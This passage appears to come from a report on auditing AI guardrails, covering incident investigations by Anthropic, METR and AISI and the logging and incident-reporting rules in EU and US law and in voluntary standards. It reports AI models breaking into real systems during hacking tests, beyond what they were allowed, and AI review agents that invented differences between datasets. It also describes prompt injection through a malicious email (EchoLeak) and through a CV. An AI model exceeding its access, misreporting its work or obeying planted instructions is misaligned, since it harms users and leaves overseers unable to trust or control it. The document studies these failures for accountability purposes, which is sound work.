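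Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a search can miss part of the records. With the help of AI agents, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and it disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

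The larger scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search well. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because the investigators already knew what they looked like. A better test would add a few dozen varied, invented incidents to the transcripts and count how many the scan caught.

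### Access and independence

The shop's auditor needs records from the shop, the payment company and the suppliers of the model and classifier. Without these records, even a well-publicised incident can remain partly unexplained. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's hidden commands from the user's requests, or had told them apart and followed the hidden commands anyway. To find out, they would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the history of changes to Copilot's defences, including the later repair.

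According to The Decoder, when an AI developer's own model has misbehaved, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

METR got only some of this from OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company, interviewed nine of its researchers in depth and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information from the report. METR states that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its findings. The original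 plan was for two days, but OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them fuller data after they pointed out gaps.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR also relied on AI agents to read them. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They overlooked data and invented differences between datasets, and METR could check only part of their work by hand.

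The largest gap for a guardrail auditor is that the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does address why the safeguards failed. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

Later arrangements look somewhat stronger. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks, which they can extend, to investigate its four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. AISI had a different conflict of interest, because it was investigating a test it had run itself. Anthropic published its own analysis of the same transcripts, but the two teams had discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence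 than if they had worked separately. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

Other outside reviews have looked for weaknesses before an incident. AISI described its joint testing with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

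AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and a company that can refuse a review has a lot of influence over the review's terms. A small business has even less leverage with a large supplier than AISI does. Before anything goes wrong, the shop would do best to have its contracts specify the auditor's access and how long each supplier must keep its records.

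## What laws and standards require

The shop has to negotiate with its suppliers over records because the law gives it little help. None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States clearly requires a business to record the result of each guardrail check. Some require tests, logs or incident reports, but a business could comply with all of them and still be unable to show that a guardrail ran on a given request.

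| Rule | Who has to do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers test them adversarially and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| California's frontier-model law | Developers report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, ban on certain sexual images | Developers of systems that could foreseeably make them need adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
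| New York's frontier-model law | Developers report safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and users of the systems keep logs; developers protect them against attack | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers may give the government early access to models | Voluntary |

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications, assess people's credit or help the police. The shop's refund assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, but a recruiter's assistant that sorts CVs probably is, so David C's example of an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is a better test of these rules.

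The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the recruiter's, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a classifier or switching to a newer model would count as a significant change.

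Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, according to aai-institute's *Record-keeping*.

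Suppose the recruiter's injection classifier times out on the applicant's CV and fails open. There is a good argument that the log must include the timeout, because it helps to identify a risk. The argument is weaker for a check that finished and passed the CV, since nothing about it seemed risky at the time. The company that built the assistant could reasonably log only blocks and errors, but then the recruiter could not show that the classifier had checked a CV it passed.

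Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system and releases it under its own name, and a deployer is a business that uses the system. A shop that builds its own assistant may be both. Providers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Data protection law can change the period. Six months would be long enough for most slow complaints, and far longer than the 14 days the shop keeps messages.

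But providers and deployers only have to keep logs they control. If the recruiter's assistant uses a classifier on a model supplier's servers, the recruiter and the assistant's provider may both lack control of the classifier's records. The Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The provider could use the agreement to obtain guardrail records, but it is unclear whether the logging rule covers those records and therefore whether the provider has to obtain them.

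Article 12 also does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. If an employee changed an entry after a complaint, the business would have broken no specific rule on log storage, though it might have broken other laws.

Businesses may also overestimate the evidence they already have. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that treat an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Similarly, a policy requiring every CV to go through a classifier does not prove that the classifier checked them all.

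### Security and adversarial testing

High-risk systems will also need protection against attack. The Act, in a passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. This seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, although the passage doesn't name it. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. For the recruiter's assistant, the declared accuracy could be how well it ranks honest CVs, which would not show how often an applicant could fool it.

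The Omnibus offers a second way to comply with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system counts as compliant if it also falls under the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products and meets that law's essential requirements. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an assessor used to ordinary software might focus on passwords and updates and pay too little attention to planted text.

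The testing duty for the most capable general-purpose models is more specific and already applies. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires their developers to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, which are those that could affect the EU's public health, security or society on a large scale. The duty falls on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, not on a shop that pays to use their models.

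The article refers to testing the model, but guardrails are outside the model. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, helps fill this gap. Companies that sign it commit to safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The code is voluntary. Developers can rely on it to show how they meet their duties, but the Omnibus confirms that following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Even thorough testing under the code would not show whether a guardrail checked a particular conversation.

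### Reporting serious incidents

Developers of these models must also track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the deadline only as "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds fixed deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It also calls for an analysis of the cause, including the inputs involved and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. That analysis would be difficult without guardrail records, so signatories have a practical reason to keep them, although the code doesn't specify which fields they must contain.

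Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report serious incidents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. Until the provider has informed the authorities, the Act also restricts changes to the system that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This could prevent an engineer from replacing the classifier before anyone had copied its settings.

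artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* dates this duty from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission proposed a reporting template in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The template could eventually encourage providers to record guardrail failures in a consistent way.

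Most incidents involving guardrails would not reach these thresholds. The Act limits "serious incidents" to outcomes such as death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The £180 theft would not qualify, even if the same attack had worked on several other customers.

### The EU rule that mentions guardrails

The Omnibus also created the EU rule that deals most directly with guardrails. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such output, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

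The regulation's recitals list refusal training, content filters and "runtime prompt guardrails" among the possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways. A developer of image-generating AI therefore has a strong reason to commission adaptive attacks on its safeguards.

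The ban doesn't require providers to log each check. One forbidden image wouldn't necessarily prove that the safeguards were inadequate, so a regulator might rely more on red-team results than on a single guardrail record. But the provider also has to correct reported misuse, and to do that it needs to know whether an image got past a working filter or came through a route with no filter.

The AI Office generally enforces the Act when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can inspect premises, copy records, appoint independent auditors and order a company to give it access to a system. It can also fine a company for misleading answers to its requests, so a company risks a fine if it tells the AI Office that its guardrail was active without having checked.

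The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents. Such an order would help an auditor who arrived before the company's normal deletion date, but it can't recover a verdict that the software never stored.

### The United States

Federal policy relies mainly on cooperation with developers. The 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

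The NSA's director uses a classified test of models' capabilities to decide which ones the framework covers. The order doesn't require anyone to test the models' safeguards, so officials could follow it fully and learn that a model was dangerous without learning how easily someone could jailbreak it.

Anthropic has promised to do more than this. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards. It has also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic argues that rules should eventually bind all frontier developers equally.

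The order doesn't name CAISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards for the government. It only requires officials to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, which houses CAISI. CAISI's access to companies' safeguards still depends mainly on voluntary agreements. The government also has compulsory powers, which it used ten days after the order to impose export controls on Fable 5. Those controls restricted who could use the model but did not set a standard for guardrail records.

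State laws go further on incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a normal deadline of 72 hours. Both laws deal with severe risks from frontier models, so a developer would not have to report most jailbreaks, and a shop that lost money on an improper refund would have nothing to report. Neither law specifies which fields a guardrail record must contain.

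The state laws also face federal opposition. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* connects the June order to one from December 2025 that sought to replace state AI laws with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers have to comply with the state laws unless Congress or a court intervenes.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for most private businesses. Its taxonomy of attacks gives testers common terms, and it has been developing guidance that adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Federal agencies must use that catalogue, which is more specific about logs than the EU's Article 12. It requires each record to establish what kind of event happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. An agency that applied this to guardrail checks would have to record the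 verdict. But each organisation chooses which kinds of event to log, so an agency could leave out checks that passed.

### Voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Independent auditors can certify that a company follows it. Under its control on event logs, companies should keep logs at least while a system is in use, but they decide most of what the logs contain. A certificate is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for the logs. It doesn't certify a particular guardrail, so an auditor investigating the stolen refund would still need the record of the guardrail's check.

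Standards bodies have also been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. It could supply the detail missing from Article 12 if it treats a guardrail check as a separate event and distinguishes a pass from a timeout.

Certification schemes for agents put more emphasis on testing with attacks. AIUC-1, launched in 2025, requires logging and repeated adversarial testing by outsiders. Repeated tests are better than a single test before release because agents and their tools change often. A customer should still ask which version the testers attacked and whether the certificate covers the product's guardrails or only its model.

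The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a voluntary agreement among more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, includes a principle of auditability for AI agents. Authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. It divides the work as follows:

| Who | Main logging tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and give users a way to inspect the agent's actions |
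| Deployer | Configure the logs for the particular use, protect them from tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts |
| Whoever coordinates several agents | Keep the records consistent across agents and organisations |

This division makes sense because each party does what it can control. A recruiter can't add a missing field to software it rents, and the developer doesn't know how long the recruiter's complaints usually take. But the division also allows a common failure, in which the developer builds a good log and the deployer never switches part of it on. A contract should therefore specify who checks that records are arriving.

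The principle is more detailed than Article 12, and an operator who followed it would probably have the applicant's CV, the model's reply and any tool calls. But it doesn't list guardrail verdicts, thresholds or versions. "Outcomes" could include a verdict, but a developer could take it to mean only the final result of the agent's task.

Part of the principle is also hard to carry out. Developers are supposed to log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions, but software can't read that influence directly from a language model. It can only store the retrieved text and the model's written reasoning, which an investigator can then test by replay.

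The EU's rule requires automatic logs but does not specify that they must be tamper-evident or complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The Consensus therefore overstates the rule when it describes regulators as converging on logs with all three properties.

### Should the rules be more detailed?

The best argument for more detail is that a company can follow the present rules, keep six months of logs, and still lack the one entry an auditor needs. A short list of required fields would prevent this and take little storage. At the shop's volume of checks, six months of guardrail records would take up about half a gigabyte. EU lawmakers listed fields in the biometric rule, which shows they are willing to do so when they consider the evidence important enough. Common fields would also let an inspector compare companies and help small businesses that don't know what to ask their suppliers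 for.

The main argument against detailed legal requirements is that guardrails change faster than laws. In early 2025, Anthropic was describing a design with separate input and output classifiers. A year later, its researchers had published a better design that scored input and output together. If a law passed in early 2025 had required a separate score for each classifier, a company might have kept the weaker system because it was easier to certify, or reported separate scores that no longer meant anything.

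More logging also puts privacy at risk, especially if a rule requires full messages when hashes and verdicts would be enough. For a recruiter, those messages contain applicants' work histories and sometimes their health problems. A company could also keep perfect records of a guardrail that misses half of all attacks, and regulators might find it easier to check those records for missing fields than to judge whether the guardrail works well.

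Most of these objections apply to rules that name a technology or require operators to record too much content. A rule could instead require an operator to record, for each guardrail check it relies on, the time, the version and settings, a hash of the text checked, the verdict or error, and the action that followed. These fields would work for a classifier, a probe or the shop's £200 limit. They would leave out most personal data, and very small businesses could meet the requirement through their suppliers.

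The list would probably be better in a technical standard than in the Act, because standards bodies can revise it more easily. The EU has some time to do this before December 2027. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring systems after release, but it requires the Commission to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. If that template covered passed checks as well as blocks and errors, a recruiter who used it could show whether the classifier had examined the applicant's CV.
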